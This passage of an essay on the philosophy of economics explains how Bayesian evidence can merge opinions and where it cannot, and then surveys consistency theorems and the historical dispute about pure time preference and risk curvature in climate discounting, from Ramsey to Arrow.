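The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking the probability one person gave in advance to the data seen so far, divided by the probability a second person gave to the same data. This ratio rises when new data fit the first person's forecasts better, and falls when they fit the second's better. If neither person rules out what the other thinks possible, the ratio eventually settles at a finite number above zero. New data would keep moving it if their forecasts kept differing, so by the time it settles, their forecasts must nearly agree.

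Results of this kind mattered to Bayesians because critics complained that personal probabilities made science subjective. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* recounts the statistician Leonard Savage's reply that objectivity is agreement about the truth, particularly when the agreement comes from shared evidence. By that standard, γ and ρ are objective only where they rest on beliefs about the world.

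Evidence cannot settle a factual disagreement between people who are each certain of their view. QuantEcon describes one person who is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another who is certain that the figure is 75%. Each gives zero probability to every other bias, so no run of tosses can change either person's mind, and their forecasts for the next toss will always differ by 45 percentage points.

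### A coin and a gamble

Suppose that Ruth and Tom watch a coin whose bias neither of them knows. Ruth's prior is Beta(1,1), which gives equal weight to every bias from 0 to 1. Tom's is Beta(10,90), which is concentrated around 0.1. Someone with a Beta(a,b) prior who has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The numbers a and b therefore work like imaginary heads and tails that a person counts along with the real ones. Tom has a hundred of these to Ruth's two, so he learns more slowly. If 60% of the tosses land heads, their estimates change as follows:

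| Tosses | Heads | Ruth's estimate | Tom's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.145 | 0.438 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.350 | 0.248 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.005 |

The first ten tosses move Ruth and Tom further apart, because Ruth responds faster to the results. After 10,000 tosses, they agree almost perfectly about the next toss, but Ruth would still give a 69% probability that the coin's long-run share of heads is above 59.75%, while Tom would give 31%. After a million tosses, their probabilities would differ by no more than about four percentage points on any question about the coin.

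Strictly speaking, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover a coin with a bias of exactly 0.6. The theorem concerns only what Ruth and Tom themselves expect, and both gave every exact bias, including 0.6, zero probability. QuantEcon notes that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why their opinions merge in this case.

Now suppose Ruth has γ = 1 and Tom has γ = 2. Someone offers each of them a gamble on the next toss, in which heads doubles their consumption and tails halves it. As before, γ = 1 makes the gain and loss equal, so Ruth accepts if she thinks heads is more likely than tails. With γ = 2 the loss is twice as large as the gain, so Tom accepts only if he thinks the probability of heads is above two thirds. After 10,000 tosses, Ruth accepts the gamble and Tom refuses it. The remaining gap between their estimates doesn't explain this, since each would make the same choice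 with the other's estimate.

Before the first toss neither had a reason to accept, because Ruth was exactly indifferent and Tom expected tails. As they saw more tosses, their beliefs converged, but they ended up making different choices. If the coin had kept landing heads 70% of the time, both would instead have eventually accepted, and at 40% both would have refused. Their difference in curvature matters only when the probability of heads lies between a half and two thirds, but within that range no number of tosses will remove their disagreement.

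### Aumann on agreeing to disagree

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence, while Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered people with the same prior and different evidence. He proved that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people can achieve it by telling each other their probabilities, provided they trust each other.

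Suppose two people share Ruth's prior and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to a half. Aumann also considers a harder version, in which neither knows how many times the other tossed. Three heads in four tosses would also lead to an estimate of two thirds, so neither can work out the other's evidence from the estimate alone, and the two may still differ after the first exchange. But if they keep revising their estimates and announcing the new ones, the estimates will eventually be equal, without either person having to describe what they saw.

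The proof starts from the set of all situations compatible with what the two people commonly know. In each of these situations, the first person would assign the event the same probability, q, whatever she had privately seen. The prior probability of the event, taken over the whole set, must therefore also be q. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since both start from the same prior and consider the same set of situations, they must assign the event the same probability.

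Aumann's theorem assumes that people share a prior. John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, and so should share a prior. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly about probabilities. But he thought the evidence inconclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds four more assumptions in the proof, including that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both follow Bayes' rule. He shows that weakening any of the four allows people with a common prior to know each other's probabilities and still disagree.

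Aumann's theorem concerns how people should respond to one another, which brings out another difference between disagreements about facts and disagreements about ends. If Tom learns that Ruth gives rain a higher probability than he does, he has some reason to think she has seen a cloud he missed. Learning that she has a lower γ gives him a similar reason to change his own only if he thinks there is a correct γ and that she may be better at judging it. A Humean would deny that there is a correct γ for hers to be evidence of.

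Yet the same could be true of priors. Aumann wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when their priors differ innately. If Ruth and Tom started with different priors for no reason, Ruth learns something about Tom but nothing about the coin when she learns his prior.

### Priors also depend on judgement

The contrast is less clear for priors, because evidence can swamp them only if the condition on what people rule out already holds. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that reason does not require anyone to meet this condition. People can't be required to keep an open mind by giving every possibility a positive probability when there are as many possibilities as numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone then has to give most exact possibilities zero, and people may choose different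 ones.

For example, suppose Ruth had put 10% of her belief on the coin being exactly fair and spread the rest evenly. Tom's prior gives some probability to every range of biases around 0.5 but none to 0.5 itself. Nielsen and Stewart prove a theorem implying that Ruth should then give a 90% chance to her beliefs merging with Tom's, and a 10% chance to the two of them ending up as far apart as possible. If the coin is exactly fair, she will become almost certain of it while he continues to give it zero probability. This disagreement is mostly harmless, because they will still agree about the next toss, or the next thousand. The disagreement between people who are certain of 30% and 75% is worse, because it affects every bet they make.

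Whether such cases are common depends on how people come by their priors. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) considers two people drawn at random and shown an endless sequence of zeros and ones. On a very loose definition of "random", the chance that they ever come to agree even about the next digit is zero. This is a good reason not to take merging for granted. But two climate scientists have had similar bodies, schooling and experience, so their priors are not random draws from everything mathematically possible, and they can often agree on which models to take seriously.

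Real people also have only finite evidence, which can move them further apart even if they all reason perfectly. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts before an election with two candidates from each of two parties. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. They then learn who won the primaries, and their probabilities move to 1/3 and 2/3. Both think the second party picked its stronger candidate, but the first expert thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate, while the second thinks it picked its stronger one. Each has updated correctly from their own prior, and the same news has doubled the gap between them. They can learn who judged the candidates better only from further evidence, perhaps the election itself.

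For an event that happens once, that evidence may come too late. If Ruth and Tom have to bet before the first toss, they bet with estimates of 0.5 and 0.1, even though 10,000 tosses would have brought their estimates close together. Many important disagreements are like this, and people may share all the available evidence and still disagree, as happened in a study of forecasters who disagreed about the dangers of AI.

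### Probabilities and discount rates in climate economics

In one case from climate economics, choosing a probability distribution looks much like making a value judgement. To decide how much to spend on preventing warming, an economist needs the expected value of an extra unit of consumption in the future, which depends heavily on a few terrible possibilities. With γ = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people who have only 1% of today's consumption. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such a collapse therefore makes a future unit worth eleven times as much as it would be if consumption were sure to stay at today's level. With γ = 1, the same chance adds only about 10%. The effect of counting the collapse thus depends on the weight γ as well as on the probability.

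Martin Weitzman argued that economists should count possibilities such as a collapse, and William Nordhaus preferred distributions that leave them out. The philosopher Corey Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that they hardly disagreed about how likely a collapse is. Both thought it very unlikely, and neither thought that anybody could say how unlikely. Weitzman inferred that models should allow for this ignorance. For example, suppose that one estimates a quantity's standard deviation from eleven observations. If one treats the estimate as exact and uses a normal distribution, the chance of a value five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If one allows for error in the estimate and uses a t distribution, the chance is about 1 in 3,700.

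Nordhaus resisted this for practical reasons. He thought that a single modeller cannot include every uncertainty, and that committees with varied expertise are better placed to weigh the rest. Dethier draws another argument from Nordhaus's work, that governments should act on today's best guesses and revise their policies when surprises come. Weitzman appealed to precaution. These reasons concern how economists should advise the public, and more temperature data would not directly show which is stronger. Dethier therefore calls the dispute methodological, and thinks it can be argued on practical and ethical grounds.

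The choice of distribution also affects the discount rate. The Ramsey equation, r = ρ + γg, treats growth as known. If growth instead varies around an average m with a standard deviation of s, following a normal curve, the equation becomes

r = ρ + γm − ½γ²s²

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and average growth is 2%. The new term lowers the rate by only 0.08 percentage points, to 4.92%, when s is 2%, but by two percentage points, to 3%, when s is 10%. Weitzman argued that this term matters much more than ρ once we allow for catastrophe.

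Dethier's main point is that the same reason can bear on both choices, and can even support either raising or lowering the discount rate. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo has argued that planners should discount later benefits a little because something outside the model, such as an asteroid strike, might happen first and change what those benefits are worth. He would add this allowance to ρ, raising the discount rate. But a planner could allow for the same shocks by making future growth more uncertain, which increases s and lowers the rate, by more for later dates. So whether taking outside shocks into account makes the future count for more or for less depends on how the planner represents them.

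This shows that one cannot settle r while treating the probabilities as a separate technical matter. It shows less about pure time preference, ρ. An allowance for asteroids, like Stern's 0.1% for extinction, reflects what might happen, so on a strict definition it is not part of ρ. A planner can include every catastrophe that Weitzman worried about and still think that welfare counts for less because it comes later. Nordhaus's practical reasons for simple models likewise don't support any particular ρ. The two choices draw on some of the same reasons, but neither determines the other.

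### How far the contrast survives

A defender of the contrast can reply that Dethier is discussing which distribution an adviser should use, which Dethier explicitly distinguishes from what she should believe. The adviser may think a collapse has some small probability and still leave it out of a model for good practical reasons. Dethier also accepts that evidence keeps reducing the room for such choices, because research can let people estimate possibilities that nobody could estimate before. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, could not rule out that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. By 2021 it gave 5°C as the top of its "very likely" range, though it had less confidence in this figure than in the bottom of the range. It is hard to imagine fourteen years of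 measurements narrowing the range of reasonable values for ρ in that way.

Even events that happen only once can expose a bad forecaster. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated one-off events, and thirty of them happen. She has plainly been overconfident, and people have reason to trust her next forecast less. A planner with a ρ of 3% cannot build up a record of this kind, because her ρ gives her no reason to expect any event over the next century more or less than another.

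Disagreements about facts differ in kind from disagreements about ends. If people disagree about whether the ice sheets will collapse, what happens to the ice sheets will show who was right, but no event can show in the same way who is right about ρ, or about the part of γ that expresses concern for the badly off. Some philosophers hold that there are truths about these weights, but they do not expect to learn them by making enough observations.

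Shared evidence can bring people closer together on some questions than on others before they have to act. Ten thousand tosses reduced the gap between Ruth and Tom from 0.4 to 0.005. Decades of climate research have narrowed the disagreement about warming, but by much less. Evidence can also narrow disagreement about γ, to the extent that people disagree about how much good an extra pound does. It may do little more to narrow disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has ever observed than disagreement about ρ, even though the catastrophe will either happen or not. Two planners who must choose that probability this year can study whatever indirect evidence exists. After that, they can only look for conflicts between the number they have chosen and their other beliefs, as people do when they disagree about ρ.

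## What proofs from consistency can settle

Mathematical proof can reveal conflicts among a person's judgements that she would never find by going through examples. Economists have proved several such theorems about curvature, γ, and pure time preference, ρ. Each starts from axioms, conditions that many people find individually reasonable, and derives a result that most of them did not expect.

### The axioms behind expected utility

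Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in its usual modern form, has four axioms about a person's preferences between gambles:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p such that a gamble giving A with probability p, and C otherwise, is exactly as good to her as B.
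4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the two gambles are otherwise alike.

The proof builds her utility function out of her preferences. The best outcome gets the number 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best in that gamble. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent, leaving only a chance of the best and a chance of the worst. The chance of the best equals the gamble's average utility, so she prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary, so only the zero point and the size of the unit can be changed.

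The axioms do not determine the shape of the utility function. Suppose someone is asked what chance of £90,000 a year, with £10,000 otherwise, would be as good as a certain £30,000. She answers 25% if γ = 0, 50% if γ = 1 and 75% if γ = 2. All three answers satisfy the axioms, and so does any other answer between 0 and 100%.

Some critics also doubt that she must have a utility function at all, and most of them reject independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in 1953. The first is between a million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million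 removed from both options, so independence requires the same answer both times. Someone who still wants to answer differently after seeing this can give up the axiom, but then her preferences will have no utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind.

### Rabin's theorem on small bets

The axioms do restrict the shape of utility once a person adds judgements about particular gambles. Rabin's theorem of 2000 starts from the seemingly harmless judgement of a woman who would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she was. If an extra dollar also never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, she must refuse an even bet to lose $1,000, however much she could win.

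Take any level of wealth, w. Because she refuses the bet there, the $110 just above w are worth less to her than the $100 just below it. Those $100 are in turn the top part of the $110 just below w, and the top part can't be worth more per dollar than the rest. In symbols:

u(w+110) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w−100) ≤ (10/11) × [u(w) − u(w−110)]

So each $110 of wealth is worth less than 10/11 as much as the $110 just beneath it. Let the first $110 above her present wealth be worth 1 unit. Everything she could win is then worth less than 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units. The first $110 she could lose is worth more than 1.1 units, the next more than 1.21, and so on. Nine such losses total $990 and are worth more than 14.9 units, so no prize can make up for an even chance of losing $1,000.

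The problem largely remains even if she would refuse the small bet only at some levels of wealth. If she would refuse it at every level from $1,000 below her present wealth to $5,500 above it, she must still turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $50,000.

The usual values of γ do not produce such refusals. Under the constant-γ formula, applied to wealth, a woman with $30,000 refuses the small bet only if γ is about 27 or more. If γ is 2, she refuses it only if she has less than $2,200. Estimating γ from how people treat small bets would therefore give a value too high to use for large ones.

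The woman can escape by taking the small bet, which she probably should do if she sees it as one of many in her life. Or she can reject the assumption that she judges outcomes by her total wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem arises for utility of wealth but not for utility of income. If she cares about the gain or loss itself, her refusals at different levels of wealth no longer combine into one steep curve. Rabin himself suspected that people refuse small bets because losses hurt them more than equal gains please them. Economists disagree about whether a theory of this kind still counts as expected utility. In any case, such a theory is of little use to a planner. Once she has counted people's disappointment, she can hardly hold that £30,000 a year is better for those who expected £20,000 than for those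 who expected £40,000.

Giving up independence is a less promising way to avoid Rabin's argument than it looks. In *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2008) showed that similar arguments apply to general theories of choice that do without expected utility.

### Endless prizes and bounded utility

Rabin's woman has a bounded utility function, since nothing she could win is worth more than 11 units. An older puzzle seems to show that everyone's utility should be bounded. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if that takes one toss, £4 if it takes two, £8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds £1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay even £50 to play. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that extra money is worth less the more you have, and with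 γ = 1 the gamble is worth only a modest sum.

Bernoulli's answer fails if the prizes grow faster. Suppose a man with γ = 1 consumes £30,000 a year. Heads on the first toss now doubles his consumption twice, to £120,000 a year. Heads on the second doubles it four times, to £480,000, heads on the third doubles it eight times, to £7.68 million, and so on. Each toss adds one doubling to the average, so the average utility is infinite. Such a gamble exists for any utility function without a ceiling.

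An infinite average conflicts with continuity. The man surely prefers the gamble to a single certain doubling, and the doubling to no change. By continuity, some small chance of playing, with no change otherwise, must be as good as the certain doubling. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing has an infinite average. He would prefer that chance to the doubling even if the game stopped after enough tosses, and letting the game continue only improves it. So he must prefer any chance of playing, however small, to any certain prize. To keep the axioms for gambles of this kind, his utility function must have a ceiling, which in the constant-γ formula means γ above 1.

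Setting γ above 1 solves only part of the problem, because utility then has no lower bound. With γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the gamble is reversed, so that ever less likely results halve consumption again and again, its average utility is minus infinity. With γ below 1, utility has a lower bound but no upper bound, and with γ = 1 it has neither. No constant γ gives utility both bounds, so anyone convinced by the argument should give up the formula, at least for extreme levels of consumption.

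A ceiling also has drawbacks. With γ = 2, a person would lose as much utility if her consumption halved as she would gain if it rose without limit. She must therefore refuse any gamble with an even chance of halving her consumption, however large the prize. She must also prefer a certain hundredfold rise to a 99% chance of any larger rise and a 1% chance of no change. Some people will find this sensible for consumption, because there is only so much one can do with money. A ceiling on the value of saving lives is much harder to accept, because rescuing another million people would count for almost nothing once enough others had been saved, even if those others lived on another continent and had nothing to do with them.

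The man with γ = 1 can instead deny that his preferences must cover gambles with infinitely many prizes. Nobody could pay out all these prizes, since heads on the fifth toss would already entitle him to about £129 trillion a year, more than the world produces. This reply is reasonable in practice, but to dismiss the gamble altogether he must give such prizes a probability of exactly zero, which is hard to justify for anything.

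### Strotz on plans that people later break

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan by her present preferences will still want to follow it later if everything turns out as she expected. He assumed the weight she gives to a future date depends on how far off it is. He proved she will keep to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate.

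Suppose that in 1956 a woman gives welfare this year a weight of 1, welfare next year 0.5 and welfare the year after 0.45. She has to choose between 10 units of welfare in 1957 and 12 units in 1958. In 1956 these are worth 5 and 5.4 to her, so she plans to wait. But in 1957 the 10 units have a weight of 1 and the 12 units a weight of 0.5, so they are worth 10 and 6, and she takes the 10, though she has learned nothing new. To avoid such reversals, 1958 must count for the same fraction of 1957 whether she looks at them from 1956 or from 1957. The same is true of every pair of neighbouring years, so her weights must fall by the same fraction each year, as they do in the formula e^(−ρt).

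Someone whose weights on later times fall at an uneven rate can commit herself in advance, or choose only among plans she knows she will keep. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he admitted he could have used the interest. He saw nothing obviously irrational in disagreeing with one's later self, provided one plans for the disagreement.

A planner can also keep uneven weights without ever breaking a plan, by tying the weights to calendar dates. Strotz might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it was his birthday, and that reason would not change as the date approached. Similarly, if a planner set a weight in 2026 for every later year and never revised the list, her plans would hold however irregular the weights were. But planners in 2126 would then have to judge their own affairs by weights chosen a century earlier, when their lifetimes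 were still remote. Someone who finds that unacceptable and also wants plans to hold has to discount at a constant rate. Strotz's proof does not determine the rate, since zero is as consistent as 1% or 20%.

### Equal treatment of endless generations

Strotz also objected that Ramsey's view that all generations should count equally becomes meaningless when endless generations have to share a limited stock, because an equal share for each is nothing. Infinite futures are a problem for ρ = 0 even without a limited stock. If every year contains some welfare, the undiscounted total is infinite, and so is the total for a future in which every year is twice as good.

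Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about ranking endless programmes of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives a later version of the result with five axioms:

1. Continuity: a small change in a future cannot drastically change its place in the ranking.
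2. Sensitivity: what the first generation gets makes a difference in at least one case.
3. Independence: how one ranks what some generations get does not depend on what the others get.
4. Stationarity: if one adds the same first generation to two futures and moves everyone else back by one period, the ranking of the two futures stays the same.
5. Monotonicity: if every generation is at least as well off in one future as in another, that future is at least as good.

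Any complete ranking that satisfies all five axioms must sum the generations' utilities with weights 1, α, α², α³ and so on, where 0 < α < 1. Impatience is not one of the axioms, but together they rule out equal weights.

Proofs from consistency do not fix α or the shape of u. A yearly α of 0.9862 corresponds to a ρ of 1.4%, and an α of 0.9737 to a ρ of 2.7%. If a dollar does as much good later as it does now, a dollar invested today must return about $16 in two hundred years to be worthwhile at 1.4%, and about $206 at 2.7%. Even the axioms' consequences for u were not clear at first. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) pointed out that Koopmans's analysis had required utility to be bounded, which he had not foreseen, and they repaired the axioms to remove that requirement.

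In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) explored what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. One of his theorems, which Lauwers says he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and continuous ranking of infinite futures can both place a future higher whenever some generation gains and none loses, and treat generations equally, so that the ranking stays the same when two of them trade places.

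Two futures are enough to show a closely related clash. Write 1 for a happy generation and 0 for an unhappy one:

a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Suppose happy and unhappy generations alternate forever, starting with a happy one in a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and an unhappy one in b = (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping each generation in a with its neighbour gives b, so someone who treats generations equally may well conclude that a and b are equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good if one unhappy generation is added to the front of each. But a with a 0 in front is b, and b with a 0 in front is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), so (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is as good as b and therefore as good as a. Yet it differs from a only in that the first generation is unhappy instead of happy, so it must be worse than a.

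One way out is to limit equal treatment to cases where finitely many generations trade places, as Diamond's condition does. This excludes the step from a to b, which moves all of them. One can then call a better than b, because its running total of happy generations is never behind and is ahead half the time. But this favours a for having its happiness earlier, which looks like the impatience that equal treatment was meant to exclude. If equal treatment instead covers every possible rearrangement, a future in which 99 generations in every hundred are happy is no better than one in which only one in every hundred is happy. Both contain infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy generations, so either can be rearranged into the other. Almost nobody believes these futures are equally good, so everyone who wants equal treatment has to limit it somewhere.

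Another way out is to drop continuity. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings then respect both equal treatment and every generation's gain. His proof doesn't describe such a ranking, and Lauwers and William Zame later proved that nobody can describe one explicitly. A planner cannot use a ranking that nobody can write down, so if she wants to keep equal treatment and count every generation's gain, she has to give up completeness and accept that some pairs of infinite futures cannot be compared. Lauwers thinks we should expect this from an unbiased position.

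She can also question whether the theorems apply to her, because they rank futures that are certain to last forever. If she expects a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, a steady level of welfare has an expected total of about a thousand years' worth, and she can compare most futures even with ρ at zero. The chance of extinction then reduces the weight of later years, as Koopmans's α does. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) similarly derive a utilitarian standard that treats people equally when the size of the population is variable and uncertain.

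### Groups whose members discount differently

A group may break its plans even if each member discounts at a constant rate and keeps all of hers. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a household that adds up the welfare of its two members. Constantine multiplies welfare by 0.5 for each day's delay, and Patience by 0.8. They can each have 10 units of welfare today or 15 tomorrow. Constantine wants the 10, and Patience wants to wait. Taking 10 each today is worth 20 in total, and taking 15 each tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the household takes the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the household plans to wait for the 15, but when the day comes it will take the 10 instead.

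The household changes its mind because Constantine's weights shrink faster than Patience's. Its daily discount factor between today and tomorrow is 0.65, the average of the two members' factors. Between the tenth day and the eleventh it is almost 0.8, because Constantine's weights are by then so small that Patience's preferences decide nearly everything. The household is therefore impatient about tomorrow and patient about the distant future, and this remains true as the days pass.

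Other methods of combining preferences share this defect with adding up welfare. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members discount at different rates, every rule for combining their utility functions must override a preference that all members share, follow one member and ignore the others, or violate what they call time consistency. Voting does not help, since it generally leads to cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In laboratory experiments, they asked people to choose payments for others who discounted at different rates. Three quarters of these planners favoured the present as the household does, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

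Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean more than keeping to a plan, so that is the condition to question here. In *Collective intertemporal choice*, Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal separate two properties that coincide for a single person who discounts at a constant rate. Time consistency, in their sense, means that a plan that is best at one date is still best at every later date. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when everything moves along the calendar by the same amount. Constantine and Patience can be time consistent if they give up time invariance. When tomorrow comes, they could keep the weights of 0.5 and 0.8 that they gave it today, instead of returning to equal weights. The comparison would then still be 13 against 13.35, and they would wait as planned.

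If they keep the old weights, Patience's welfare counts for about 110 times as much as Constantine's after ten days. She can say that this is a fair bargain, because he cared little about the tenth day when they made the plan, and he got more of what he wanted at the beginning. He can reply that he now cares about the tenth day as much as she does. A government that combines its citizens' discount rates faces a worse version of this problem, because the citizens who live under the plan in 2126 took no part in the bargain.

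### Deciding which judgement to give up

People who accept the same proof can draw opposite conclusions from it. Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but he set it aside because it conflicted with his axioms. He later wrote that denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin". According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, Arrow also accepted Koopmans's argument, though perhaps reluctantly. Mintz-Woo (2019) reports in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that Broome instead took the absurdity of the conclusion as a reason to reject continuity.

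Broome's reading has some merit. Whether a ranking is continuous depends on what counts as a small change in an infinite future, and Lauwers notes that different measures of distance make continuity a different condition. On one measure, every ranking is continuous, so the axiom excludes nothing. It seems odd to let such a technical condition decide how much our descendants matter. But the two-stream example did not use continuity, so dropping the axiom does not resolve every conflict.

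Lauwers also gives an example in which Koopmans's choice favours felling a forest that could support every generation. Under the first plan, generations live off the forest for ever at a utility of 0.25 each. Under the second, the first n generations hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n fell the trees and get 1 each, and everyone after them gets 0. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the first plan is worth 0.25. The second is worth 0.1(1−q) + q(1−q), where q is the share of the weight that belongs to everyone after the first n generations. This value peaks at 0.3025 when q is 0.45. For any low ρ above zero, some n brings q close to 0.45, so felling the forest comes out better. Lowering ρ to 0.1% per generation only means that about 800 generations hold back before the felling begins. Someone who is surer that the forest should stand than she is of stationarity or independence can fairly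 use the example against those axioms.

Rawls described a process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other, and consistency proofs show exactly where an adjustment is necessary. A proof can force someone to change her mind only if she holds all the judgements it shows to be incompatible, and she must still choose which to drop. One planner may set ρ at zero and admit that some infinite futures cannot be compared. Another may set it at 1% and accept that the forest will eventually be lost. Both can know every theorem described here, and neither has made a logical mistake.

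## The dispute over discounting, from Ramsey to Stern and Nordhaus

Philosophers and economists have argued about the right value of ρ for more than a century. The argument now has practical consequences, because economists who advise on climate change have to compare the cost of cutting emissions today with damage several generations from now. Most of the economists involved use the same formula for total welfare, so their dispute is a good place to see what arguing about weights achieves.

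### Whether the date of a benefit matters

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the English utilitarian Sidgwick (1907) thought that utilitarians should count the happiness of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including people not yet born. He held that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view (quoted in Quotewise, a collection of quotations). He made an exception only for our greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect later people, or whether those people will exist at all.

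Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, explains that this view rests on the principle that a moral judgement may treat two people differently only if they differ in some morally relevant way. Being richer is such a difference, but being born later doesn't seem to be. Arrow points out that nuclear waste policy already follows this principle. It requires stores to be very unlikely to leak for ten thousand years, although even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

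Other economists mostly condemned time preference without arguing against it. Ramsey attributed it to weakness of imagination, Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called it a polite expression for rapacity. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, agrees with Ramsey that ρ should be about zero, but admits that Ramsey's remark only expresses a belief, without an argument for it.

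Ramsey knew that weighting present and future enjoyment equally would require people alive now to save a great deal. In his illustrative table, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple explanation. The family is saving to reach Bliss, which in the table is 8 units of enjoyment a year. While it lives on £200 a year it enjoys only 3 units, so it loses 5 units for each year that Bliss is delayed. If it saves £300 a year, spending one more pound now delays Bliss by 1/300 of a year, a loss of 5/300, or 1/60 of a unit. At that level of spending, an extra pound also adds about 1/60 of a unit of enjoyment. The gain and the loss are equal, so the family cannot do better by saving more or less.

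Ramsey admitted this was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving. He thought population growth was a reason to save even more, and that inventions that make income easier to earn were a reason to save less. He considered his most serious omission to be the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy the savings.

### Arrow on excessive sacrifice

Ramsey kept equal weights despite the heavy saving they required, which Arrow thought was a reason to give them up. Arrow imagined a world that lasts forever, where goods are perishable and only the first generation can invest. Whatever it gives up provides a small benefit to every later generation. With ρ at zero, the endless gains outweigh any loss to the first generation, so it ought to sacrifice still more however much it has already given up, a conclusion Arrow thought nobody could accept.

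He expected critics to say that no such investment exists, so he also considered a less artificial case in which every generation can invest at the same fixed return. Ramsey had shown that if ρ is zero, each generation should then save 1/γ of its income, whatever the return. The estimates Arrow relied on put γ at 1.5 or less, so each generation would have to save at least two thirds of its income. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that ρ must be positive and very tentatively suggested 1%. With γ at 1.5, this gives a social discount rate of just under 3% if consumption grows by 1.2% a year, and 4% if it grows by 2%.

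Arrow's argument shows that most people cannot comfortably accept both ρ = 0 and γ = 1.5, but it doesn't show which of the two they should change. If γ is 3, the share to save falls to a third even with ρ at zero. Arrow's own remedy is to raise ρ, but if investments return 4%, a ρ of 1% reduces the share only from two thirds to a half, and someone who finds two thirds unacceptable may well feel the same about a half.

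Another reply is that Arrow confused what would be best with what people have to do. Greaves separates the two questions in *Discounting for climate change*, and notes that many philosophers think people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them even when they could do more good for strangers. Someone who agrees can set ρ at zero when comparing futures and still deny that anyone has a duty to save two thirds of their income.

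### Favouring people close to us

Arrow himself developed a version of this idea, proposing that each generation give full weight to its own welfare and the same lower weight to the welfare of every later generation. If the lower weight is 0.5, people in 2026 apply it to welfare in both 2126 and 2226. With a constant ρ of 1%, they would instead use weights of 0.37 for 2126 and 0.14 for 2226.

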